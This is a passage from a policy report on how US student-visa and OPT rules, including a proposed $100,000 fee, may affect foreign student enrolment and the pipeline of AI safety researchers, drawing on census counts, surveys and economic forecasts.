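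In its agenda entry, DHS mentions fraud, national security, the displacement of American workers and closer oversight of universities, but does not specify what it would change. EIG Law's *DHS Confirms Review of OPT and STEM OPT* suggests the rule could change who is eligible, how long OPT lasts, what graduates must report or what employers must do.

Stricter reporting would be a nuisance for most safety researchers, but a shorter OPT would do much more harm. If DHS abolished the STEM extension before Nandini could use it, she would have one H-1B draw after graduation instead of three. At wage Level II, that would cut her chance of selection from about 67% to 31%.

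## Counts of foreign students and OPT workers

The effect of any change to OPT depends on how many foreign students could use it. New arrivals fell sharply in autumn 2025 and again in 2026. The number of people working on OPT kept rising for a year after the first decline, then dropped too. There is no separate count of people who want to work on AI safety, so the closest figures are for computer science PhDs.

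### The census and the autumn survey

The Institute of International Education (IIE), a non-profit, produces two counts. Its Open Doors census draws on more than 2,000 institutions and covers a whole academic year. Its autumn survey is quicker but smaller, with 809 institutions in the 2026 edition. The census figures below come from Childs (2026), *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*, and the survey figures come from Alonso.

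| Group | Census, 2025/26 compared with 2024/25 | Survey, fall 2026 compared with fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign students, including OPT | −3% | −9% |
| New students | −18% | −15% |
| Undergraduates | −0.3% | −3% |
| Graduate students | −13% | −15% |
| Master's students | −22% | – |
| Doctoral students | +3% | – |
| People on OPT | +14%, to 335,785 | −6% |

The number of new international students fell 18%, from 277,118 to 228,123, according to *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data* (Nair, 2026). In the 2026 survey, the biggest decline was again among master's students.

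Applying the survey's percentages to the census totals is no substitute for the next year's census, because many institutions did not take part in the survey. The survey has been accurate recently, though. The fall 2025 edition covered institutions with 63% of all foreign students, according to IIE's *Four Things To Know About the Fall 2025 Snapshot* (2025). It found declines of 17% in new students and 12% in graduate students, as WTOP's *U.S. International Student Enrollment Is Down* (2025) reported, and the census later found declines of 18% and 13%.

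The 3% overall fall in IIE's census understates the decline in enrolled students because IIE counts people on OPT as students. Without them, the total fell by about 8%, from roughly 883,000 to 810,000.

A third count, by the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from universities, shows a smaller decline. Foreign graduate enrolment fell by 6%, or nearly 10,000 students, in fall 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Enrollment at US Colleges Sinks, First Time in Years* (2026). Those figures imply a starting total of about 165,000, roughly a third of IIE's, so the Clearinghouse evidently identifies only some foreign graduate students.

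### Why OPT rose while admissions fell

Most people on OPT started their degrees at least two years earlier. A hypothetical university admits 100 foreign master's students and 100 foreign PhD students every autumn. The master's takes two years and the PhD takes six, close to the 5.6-year median for computing doctorates in NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Everyone graduates and spends three years on OPT. In autumn 2025 both intakes drop to 80 and stay there.

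| Autumn | New master's students | On OPT after a master's | New PhD students | PhD students enrolled | On OPT after a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| 2025 | 80 | 300 | 80 | 580 | 300 |
| 2027 | 80 | 280 | 80 | 540 | 300 |
| 2029 | 80 | 240 | 80 | 500 | 300 |
| 2031 | 80 | 240 | 80 | 480 | 280 |
| 2033 | 80 | 240 | 80 | 480 | 240 |

The smaller master's classes start to reduce OPT numbers in 2027, and the smaller PhD classes start to do so only in 2031. In both cases, the full effect takes another two years.

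In practice, some master's courses last a year, and many graduates never apply for OPT or cannot extend it. In the census, 58% of graduates on OPT were in their first year and 42% were on the STEM extension.

Even so, the 6% fall in OPT in autumn 2026 came too early for the smaller 2025 intake to explain much of it. Andrews and Shaffer report in *New Data Show Significant Declines in International Student Enrollment* that graduate enrolment had already begun to fall in 2024/25. A master's student who started then would have finished in 2026. USCIS's hold on applicants from travel-ban countries probably also contributed. Alonso says the exact cause is uncertain and reports that the backlog for OPT after graduation was about four months in early summer. If the example is roughly right, OPT will probably fall further from 2027 even if DHS drops its proposed fee.

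### How many students use OPT

When DHS proposed the fee, it suggested that OPT could not matter much to students because only about 20% of people in F-1 status used it in 2024. The Institute for Progress responds that, according to DHS's SEVIS data, 54% of F-1 graduates use OPT, including 64% of STEM graduates and 67% of PhD graduates.

Both sets of figures can be right because they have different denominators. DHS divided one year's OPT participants by all enrolled foreign students, most of whom were not about to graduate. The Institute for Progress counted only people who had finished a degree.

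Suppose a university has 400 foreign students on four-year courses, 100 graduate each year, and 54 of those graduates take 12 months of OPT. DHS's method divides the 54 by all 400 students and gives 13.5%, while the institute's divides by the 100 graduates and gives 54%. For a six-year PhD with 100 graduates a year, the 67% rate would become 67 out of 600, or 11%, under DHS's method. DHS's method therefore makes OPT look least important for the students who take longest to graduate, although PhD graduates use it more than most.

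DHS's percentage also changes for reasons unrelated to graduates' choices. Calculated the same way, the census percentage rose from about 25% in 2024/25 to 29% in 2025/26, partly because fewer new students arrived. If more graduates took the STEM extension, the percentage would also rise, because each would be counted for up to three years.

For a prospective student, the graduate rate is the better guide to whether she will use OPT. The rate does not measure how many students would have gone elsewhere without OPT, which DHS needs to know to predict a fee's effect. The remaining third of PhD graduates did not necessarily leave the country, since some will have gone straight to an H-1B at a university, for example. The 67% covers all subjects, and there is no separate rate for people who went into AI safety.

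### Visas issued, and the difference between India and China

Policy changes affect visa counts sooner than they affect enrolment. Consulates issued 36% fewer F-1 visas from May to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to The PIE News' *US visa issuance fell by 36% last summer* (2026). Over the whole of 2025, student visas fell by 23%, according to Alexander's *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (2026).

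The visa counts in the next table come from a Center for Immigration Studies analysis reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *Indian students hit hardest US visas fall 62 percent, twice than China* (2026). The other rows come from the Open Doors census.

| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 visas, May to August 2024 | 58,694 | 61,075 |
| F-1 visas, May to August 2025 | 22,149 (−62%) | 40,034 (−34%) |
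| Graduate students, 2025/26 | 116,609 (−34%) | 114,043 (−5%) |
| On OPT, 2025/26 | 182,201 (+27%) | 61,545 (−1%) |

India accounts for nearly all of the change in the national totals. The number of foreign graduate students fell by about 63,000, and the number from India fell by about 60,000. The number of people on OPT rose by about 41,000, and Indians accounted for about 39,000 of that increase. More Indians are now on OPT than in American graduate schools, so the number on OPT is likely to fall steeply as they finish.

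The number of Indian graduate students fell by 34%, about as much as one would expect if most were on two-year master's courses. Roughly half of the students on such courses are new each year, so a 62% fall in arrivals would reduce the total by about 31%. For six-year PhDs, the same fall in arrivals would reduce the total by about 10% in the first year.

China's decline began earlier. Its count for summer 2025 was almost 50% below the average for the previous nine years, excluding 2020, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026). That average must have been nearly 80,000, so the 2024 figure of 61,075 was already well below it.

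Iranians received more than 3,000 student visas in 2024 and over 90% fewer in 2025, when the travel ban began.

Visas fell twice as fast as new enrolment, and NAFSA cautions that a drop in one does not translate directly into an equal drop in the other. Canadians don't need a visa to study in the United States. IIE also counts students as new when they first enrol at a particular university, so an Indian student who finishes a master's in Texas and starts a PhD in Illinois counts as new but may not need a new visa. Some visas also go to students renewing an old one partway through a degree.

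The latest monthly visa figures public in October ran only to February, so they did not cover summer 2026, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Temporary Visa Holders in the United States*. Temporary visas of all kinds were down 23% from October to February, but most of those go to tourists and business travellers.

### New foreign PhD students in computer science

The best count for research careers is the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends each autumn to US and Canadian departments that award computing PhDs. The fall 2024 figures below come from Siek and Batten (2025) in *Taulbee Survey 2024*, and the fall 2025 figures come from the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*.

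| New computer science PhD students | Fall 2024 | Fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 2,162 | 1,798 |
| Citizens and permanent residents | 965 | 780 |
| Residency unknown | 439 | 225 |
| Total | 3,566 | 2,803 |
| Foreign share, where residency is known | 69% | 70% |

The number of new foreign students was 17% lower in 2025, but part of that fall may be due to different departments answering in the two years. The Computing Research Association avoids this problem by following 63 departments and schools that report every year. Their new computer science PhD students, foreign and American together, fell by 15% to 1,446. Since the foreign share hardly changed in the full survey, the number of new foreign students probably fell by about 14% or 15%.

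Nobody has published the equivalent number for fall 2026. The association kept its last survey open until February, so the 2026 results are unlikely before next year. The nearest evidence is the Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026), which found that foreign applications and offers of admission for fall 2026 fell at both master's and doctoral level, though less for doctorates. These findings cover all subjects and don't count enrolments, so they suggest another small intake in computer science but don't show its size.

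Total doctoral enrolment in the same 63 departments and schools rose by 5% to a record 10,056 in 2024–25. The Computing Research Association explains in its account of the survey's methods that the 15% fall is for students who started the following autumn, so the record total does not include that smaller intake.

Even when the dates match, as they do in Open Doors, a total can rise while admissions fall. Suppose 100 students start in a department in 2024 and 85 in 2025, when 80 older students finish. The intake has fallen by 15%, but the department has five more students than before. The same was still true of the 63 departments and schools, where 1,446 students started in autumn 2025 after 1,351 had earned doctorates in the previous year. Across a broader group of 123 units, covering all computing fields, total doctoral enrolment has already fallen by 2.2%.

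The number of new PhD students in the 63 peaked at 1,714 in 2021, and many of them will finish in 2026 or 2027. Safety employers hiring new PhDs next year will therefore choose from one of the largest graduating classes so far. They may first notice the smaller class that entered in 2025 among interns, in about 2028. The Computing Research Association expects the number of PhDs awarded to fall in the early 2030s.

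### Visa policy, funding, cost and jobs

The counts do not record why anyone stayed away, but comparing groups helps to narrow down the causes.

Visa restrictions best explain the sharp drop in Indian arrivals. Student and exchange visas fell by half in June 2025, during the interview pause. In August, Chinese numbers partly recovered, while India's were still down 66%. An Indian education consultant told The PIE News that students could not book interviews for about two and a half months. High tuition or a weak American job market would not have opened such a gap between the two countries so suddenly. But F-1 visas were already down 14% before the pause, possibly in part because the government had begun revoking visas and ending SEVIS records that spring.

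In computer science PhDs, funding probably mattered more than visas. The numbers of new foreign and resident students fell by similar proportions, but the foreign number should have fallen more if visas had been the main problem. A shortage of applicants is an unlikely reason, because between 2022 and 2025 foreign applications to the departments that report every year rose by 88% and domestic ones by 44%. The number of applicants rose by less than this if each person applied to more departments. Departments seem to have offered fewer places or filled fewer of them.

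Data from physics offer some support for this explanation. AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025) estimates that first-year graduate enrolment in physics fell by 7% to 9% in fall 2025. More than half of the programmes that had planned a smaller intake cited lost or uncertain federal funding. AIP also found that visa disruption significantly affected foreign students. Computer science may depend less on federal grants, and no comparable survey separates the effects of funding and visa problems in that field.

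The job market may have put off some master's students, who usually pay for their own degrees and need a salary afterwards. Computing enrolment fell at every level in fall 2025, including by 14.0% among American and foreign graduate students combined, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Encoura, a firm that studies university recruitment, links weaker interest in computer science to news of technology layoffs and the rise of AI. The number of new bachelor's students in computer science fell by 12.9% in the departments that the Taulbee Survey follows every year, but the number in all computing fields rose by 1.2% across a broader group. None of these counts includes data on tuition or living costs, so they cannot separate the effect of cost from that of poor job prospects.

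The totals also don't show whether the students who didn't come were stronger or weaker than those who did. Departments have many applicants for each place, so they may be able to replace someone who couldn't get a visa with someone just as good. But the strongest applicants tend to have offers from other countries, so they may be the quickest to give up if a consulate is slow.

The link between these counts and AI safety is even weaker. Siek and Batten report that 545 of the 2,352 computing PhDs awarded in 2023–24 were in AI and machine learning, with no specialty recorded for another 545. They have no category for safety, and some safety researchers come from security, theory or other specialties. If one in 50 new foreign computer science PhD students went on to a safety job, the fall 2025 intake would include about 36 future safety researchers. A 15% drop from the year before would mean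 about six fewer, too small a change to detect in any of these counts.

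## Surveys, forecasts and reports of students choosing other countries

The counts show that fewer foreign students are arriving, but not where the missing students went or why. Evidence on those questions is stronger the closer it is to a real choice. University staff can only report what they hear. Students can describe their plans, which may change, and economists can predict choices from how people responded to costs in the past. Individual accounts describe real decisions one at a time, while records of enrolment or jobs abroad cover many. Very little of this evidence is about AI safety in particular.

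### What universities say

Alonso reports that in IIE's fall 2026 survey, 60% of institutions attributed falling enrolment partly to students choosing other countries, and 95% said prospective students would look elsewhere if OPT were limited. Both figures are second-hand, because university staff answered the survey rather than students. Staff know who turned down an offer or didn't arrive, but often don't know where those people went. They hear even less from people who never applied.

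The 60% is a share of the institutions that reported a decline, not of all 809 that took part, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). It also counts universities, not students. Suppose ten universities each lose 50 students, and staff at each of six universities know of five who went to Canada. Then 60% of the universities can report that students chose other countries, but the known cases make up only 30 of the 500 missing students, or 6%.

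Universities could give more than one reason, and the reasons overlap. They cited visa applications (88%) and travel restrictions (70%) more often than students choosing other countries, and costs (45%) less often. A student who couldn't get a visa interview in time and enrolled in Toronto instead would fit under both visas and other countries. Choosing another country is often the result of a visa problem, so it makes little sense to treat the two as rival explanations.

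The 95% figure is a prediction about a policy that does not yet exist. The Korea Times words it more weakly than Alonso, saying that students would "likely consider" other countries, which strong applicants already do. Universities also benefit from OPT because it helps them recruit students who pay full tuition. They may well be right that limits would reduce their enrollment, but the 95% figure doesn't show by how much.

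In the Council of Graduate Schools' 2026 survey, graduate schools said that students who declined offers had cited the visa process and the cost of study, and 43% mentioned difficulties with funding. About 83% said that admitted students had waited longer for visas, and 60% had heard current students worry about losing OPT. By the schools' account, visas were only part of the reason students declined offers.

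In the same survey, 78% of institutions expected the four-year limit on stays to reduce applications. A judge has since struck down that limit, so their prediction can't be tested unless DHS revives the limit.

Some of the students missing in fall 2025 had only postponed their studies. Fortune (2025) reported that almost three-quarters of surveyed universities let foreign students start in the spring instead, and more than half let them wait until fall 2026. But new enrollment fell again in fall 2026, so the late starters were too few to offset the decline.

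In a 2025 survey of prospective students, two-thirds said they would probably or definitely enrol in the US. Public statements can be much less careful than surveys. For example, the general counsel of the American Association of University Professors said in CBS News' *Fewer foreign students studying at U.S. universities due to Trump administration policies* that "no one aspires to send their kids to get educated in the U.S."

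### What students say they would do

The Institute for Progress, which opposes the OPT fee, surveyed current F-1 students and recent graduates and reported in October 2026 that they would be 40–80% less likely to try to stay in the United States under fees like the one DHS proposed. The range was 40–82% for fields eligible for the STEM extension. If 64 in 100 students would otherwise try to stay, a 40% drop would leave 38 and an 80% drop would leave 13.

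The institute's executive summary does not give the wording of the questions, the number of respondents or how the institute recruited them, so the range is hard to weigh. It especially matters whether the questions assumed that students would pay the $100,000 fee themselves, because a graduate who would not pay it might stay if an AI company did.

Institute for Progress and NAFSA's *Surveys on International Talent Pipelines* (2025) gives these details for earlier surveys, from August and September 2025, which came before the proposed fee and asked about ending OPT altogether.

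| | Current students and postdocs | Prospective students |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,039 | 611 |
| Recruited by | Scientific societies, led by the American Physical Society, and the National Postdoctoral Association | Three companies that recruit students for universities around the world |
| At PhD level | 510 | 111 |
| In computing, or interested in it | 70 | 169 |

The survey asked current students to "think back to your decision to enroll in a US program" and say how likely they would have been to enrol without OPT. It asked prospective students how likely they would be to enrol without it. It also asked both groups about a four-year limit on stays and about restricting H-1Bs to very well-paid workers.

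Answers at PhD level differ widely. The table gives the share who said they probably or definitely would not enrol (prospective students) or would not have enrolled (current students). It covers prospective students who were likely to enrol under the existing rules and current students who wanted to stay in the US after their degree.

| Change in the rules | Current PhD students | Prospective PhD students |
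|---|---|---|
| No OPT | 64% of 337 | 8% of 64 |
| Stays of at most four years without an extension | 49% of 337 | 0% of 66 |
| H-1Bs only for the highest paid | 56% of 337 | 2% of 66 |

Current students know better how much they need OPT, because many will soon be looking for a job. But they have already enrolled, so they give up nothing by saying they would have stayed away, and they can easily use the question to protest against a policy. Prospective students were describing a choice they still had to make, but they may underestimate how hard it is to find a sponsor, and 27% were unsure what they would do without OPT. The true effect of ending OPT on PhD enrolment probably lies between 8% and 64%, a range too wide to be much help in planning policy.

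The H-1B question also described a harsher rule than the weighted draw that DHS later adopted. Under the hypothetical rule, only the best-paid jobs would qualify, whereas an entry-level offer still gets one entry in the DHS draw.

The survey's summary mistakenly gives 54% as the share of current respondents who would not have enrolled without OPT. The answers in the detailed tables add up to 59%. The 54% matches the share who would be unlikely to try to stay if OPT ended.

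Among PhD students who planned to stay, 49% said they would be unlikely to try to stay without OPT, 29% were unsure and 22% would still try. These results are more relevant to safety employers than the enrolment question because they concern people already in the country. But only 70 of the 1,039 respondents were in computing, compared with 361 in the physical or natural sciences. Without OPT, a physicist may have no employer ready to sponsor her, while an AI company might file an O-1A petition for someone it badly wanted. Neither survey used a random sample, and people worried about their visas were probably more likely to answer.

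Another survey suggests that students now plan to work in the United States for less time after graduating. FWD.us, an advocacy group that favours more immigration, commissioned the survey, which covered people considering advanced STEM degrees there. The share who expected to work in the country for three years or less after graduating was 8 percentage points higher than in 2021, and the share considering four years or more was 13 points lower. OPT also lasts three years with the STEM extension. If students follow these plans, safety teams could still hire them but would lose many just as they were ready to lead projects.

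### Forecasts of the fee's effect

The Institute for Progress also says the fee could reduce OPT participation by 23–99%. It attributes this range to a recent economics paper, evidently Michael Clemens's *Taxes on High-Skill Immigration* (2026), whose results for master's graduates range from about 24% to 99%. Clemens, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Brain Freeze* with two of the institute's staff and thanks both in the newer paper. The forecast is therefore not independent of the fee's opponents, though he publishes his method, so others can check it.

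The forecast depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to a change in price. If a university raises its price by 10% and 3% fewer students enrol, the elasticity is −0.3.

Clemens estimated how price affects foreign students' enrolment, using what public universities charged out-of-state students between 2002 and 2024. Because a popular university can charge more and still attract more students, he removed the part of each price that in-state tuition, state funding, past enrolment and similar factors could explain, and used the remaining differences. The estimated price elasticity of enrolment was −0.21 for bachelor's degrees and −0.29 for master's degrees.

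Suppose a two-year master's costs $60,000 and the student also has to pay the $100,000 fee. The total price rises to $160,000, equivalent to about ten successive increases of 10%. At an elasticity of −0.29, each increase reduces the number of remaining students by about 2.7%, so the fee would cut the number by about a quarter overall.

Clemens treats this as the smallest likely fall in OPT. A prospective student compares the price with the combined value of the degree and OPT, but a graduate has already paid for the degree and compares the fee with the value of OPT alone. Suppose a student values her degree at $50,000 more than it costs and OPT at $60,000. She would still enrol if the degree cost $100,000 more, because the degree and OPT together are worth $110,000 more to her than the degree's current cost, but after graduating she would not pay $100,000 for OPT.

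The range is wide mainly because nobody knows who would end up paying. The table gives his estimates for a total of $100,000 over three years. The first two rows are weighted towards the universities whose graduates use OPT most.

| Who pays | Fall in OPT, bachelor's graduates | Fall in OPT, master's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Student | At least 11% | At least 24% |
| University | 46% | 99% |
| Employer | 43–73% | 43–73% |

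He assumes that universities will not pay more than they earn from a student after teaching costs. He puts this surplus on a master's student at about $38,000 a year at private universities and just under $10,000 at public ones. Over two years, that comes to about $76,000 and just under $20,000, both less than the $100,000 fee. Bachelor's students pay for four years and bring in more each year, so the surplus would still cover the fee for about half of them. The estimates of teaching costs are rough, and the public master's figure has a standard error of about $16,000, larger than the surplus itself.

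The 99% figure suggests that universities would not absorb the fee for master's students. It is a poor prediction of how many of those students would lose OPT, because a university facing a loss could ask the student or employer to pay.

Employers respond more strongly than students because they can often hire someone else. Clemens takes elasticities of −3 to −5 from a study by the economist George Borjas, which estimated that employers would still make 45–64% of H-1B hires under a $100,000 charge. Spread over three years, the OPT fee would add about 30% to a salary of $112,600. With these elasticities, hiring would fall by an estimated 54–73% if the fee is compared with salary alone, or 43–61% if benefits and other labour costs are included.

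Safety employers often pay far more than that. For a researcher on METR's lowest advertised salary of $285,548, the fee would add about 12% a year. The same elasticities imply a fall of 28–42%. Even this estimate may be too high, because the elasticities describe employers who can readily find substitutes, and METR may not think another applicant would do the work as well.

Clemens excludes PhD graduates from the forecast because universities and grants often pay for their studies, and because they have more ways to stay, such as the O-1A. The forecast is therefore much less useful for people like Nandini than for master's graduates who go into safety engineering.

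His estimates also use small price changes to predict the effect of a very large one. The unexplained differences in tuition were mostly within about a third, but the fee in the example above raises the price by 167%. Students who can borrow enough to cover a slightly higher price may be unable to borrow another $100,000.

DHS assumes the opposite, that only non-STEM graduates would use OPT less. According to Shen, DHS reasons that universities would pay $100,000 for three years of STEM OPT because this costs less per year than paying $70,000 for one year. But the graduate and her employer get most of the benefit, so the lower yearly price gives a university little reason to pay.

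A forecast of no change is implausible for STEM graduates in general. It could be nearly right for AI PhDs with offers from large companies, because those companies can pay and have strong reasons to. An AI policy researcher with a politics degree is in the group that even DHS expects to shrink.

The institute also estimates that, after ten years, the fee would leave the high-skill STEM workforce 6.3% smaller and GDP 1.2% smaller. These figures are averages across several scenarios, and they add assumptions about how many graduates would leave and how much each contributes to the economy. They can't show what would happen to a field as small as AI safety.

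### Individual accounts

Andres Pulido, the University of Florida graduate who waited months for his OPT permit, is one of the clearer individual cases of immigration policy leading someone to look for work abroad. He began applying for jobs in other countries only after USCIS failed to decide his application. But his field was not AI safety, and he had not yet left when Inside Higher Ed reported his case.

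Most other accounts are second-hand. According to The Korea Times, Ted Mitchell, president of the American Council on Education, described graduate students who had started their courses and then decided "the risk is too high". The Economy League, a research group in Philadelphia, has relayed reports of students looking for postdoctoral positions abroad because they are unsure of their status. Both accounts are about people who would give something up by leaving, so they are stronger evidence than remarks by people who were never likely to come. Neither gives enough detail to judge whether a visa was the main reason.

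Judging whether visa trouble led someone to choose another country requires knowing what she was offered in each country and what she would have done with secure status in the United States. Suppose a safety researcher turns down a job in Berkeley for one in London. Visa trouble is a good explanation if the London salary was lower and her partner wanted to live in California. But if she grew up in London and preferred the team there, she might have made the same choice with a green card. The same caution applies to prominent returnees such as Yang Zhilin, who could have been attracted by the chance to start an AI company in Beijing whatever the American visa rules were.

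None of these people is known to work on AI safety. Researchers who do could help by saying publicly which offers they declined and why. Their accounts would still not show how common such decisions are, because someone who left after a visa refusal has more reason to write about it than someone who went home to be near her parents.

### How students responded to earlier rule changes

Clemens cites several studies of how foreign students responded to changes in the rules on work after graduation. When past expansions of STEM OPT increased the time graduates could expect to work by about 142%, foreign enrolment rose by about 30% for master's degrees and 18% for bachelor's degrees. Foreign enrolment dropped by 10% when the annual H-1B cap fell by two-thirds in 2003.

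These actual choices show that work rights affect where people study, but they suggest a smaller response than the surveys do. A two-thirds cut in H-1B places reduced the number of foreign students at American universities by about a tenth, whereas 53% of current students and postdocs in the 2025 survey said they would not have come if H-1Bs had gone only to the highest paid.

Clemens uses the earlier studies to estimate how a fall in OPT would affect enrolment. He estimates that OPT would fall by at least 19% if students paid the fee and by 79% if universities paid it. By his method, a 19% fall would reduce foreign bachelor's and master's enrolment by about 2–4%, and a 79% fall would reduce it by about 15–27%. Students might respond more strongly now than they did in 2003, because the fee would come on top of revocations, travel bans and longer waits for visas.

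The best recent evidence on departures is the jump in foreign physics PhDs leaving the country. It also shows what people chose, but not why.

Admissions figures from other countries would not show by themselves whether students are choosing those countries over the United States. If foreign enrolment rose in Canada, some of the extra students might have given up on the United States, but others might never have applied there. A better test would be for an American computer science department to look up where the PhD applicants who declined its offers in 2024, 2025 and 2026 are now. Most doctoral students have a university web page, so this would take a few days for each department and would show whether more of them were choosing universities outside the United States.

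### When a student abroad is a loss to US safety research

The loss to American safety research is smaller than the number of students who choose other countries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 people who would have started computing PhDs in the United States go elsewhere, and that one in 50 of them would have ended up in an American safety job. The loss is then ten people. If departments give 300 of the places to applicants who are just as likely to go into safety, it falls to four. If one of the original ten later joins a team in San Francisco, it falls to three. Any real estimate would need a figure for each of these steps.

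**Replacement by US applicants.** American applicants did not make up for missing foreign computer science PhD students in fall 2025, probably because departments had less money. If a department cuts a place to save money, nobody fills it, but the loss is not caused by visas.

Americans could also take the safety jobs. *The Effect of Retaining High-Skilled International Graduates*, by Kwon, Lee and Monras, compares local areas more exposed to the 2016 lengthening of the STEM extension with a weighted mix of other areas chosen to match their earlier trend. The more exposed areas gained foreign graduates, new companies and more demand for skilled Americans. This suggests that losing foreign graduates would not free up the same number of jobs for Americans, because some of those jobs would never be created.

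AI safety may not follow the pattern of a whole local economy, because the loss from graduates going abroad can depend much more on who leaves than on how many. A non-profit with 200 good applicants for five funded research posts can fill them all without hiring a foreign graduate. But if only one applicant could lead a project on deception and she can't get a visa, the organisation may drop the project and the junior jobs that went with it.

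A student who does a PhD in Toronto can join an American safety team afterwards on a cap-exempt H-1B or an O-1A, without F-1 status or OPT. But MacroPolo found that, in the past, most foreign AI researchers at American institutions came for graduate school. Someone who studies outside the US may also miss the summer internships that introduce students to American safety teams.

A researcher at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London can work on the same problems as one in California. If she publishes a better test for deception, American companies can use it the next day. The United States has lost an employee and the taxes she would have paid, but safety research has lost little. An American non-profit can also employ someone in another country if the work can be done remotely.

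Some AI safety work is harder to do from abroad. An American company may let only its own staff in the United States study an unreleased model, and a US government body may want advisers who can attend meetings in Washington. A researcher who goes abroad may also find no safety job there, take one in advertising or finance, and leave the field altogether. The 2025 surveys had no question about what work students would do if they went elsewhere, so they do not measure how often this would happen.
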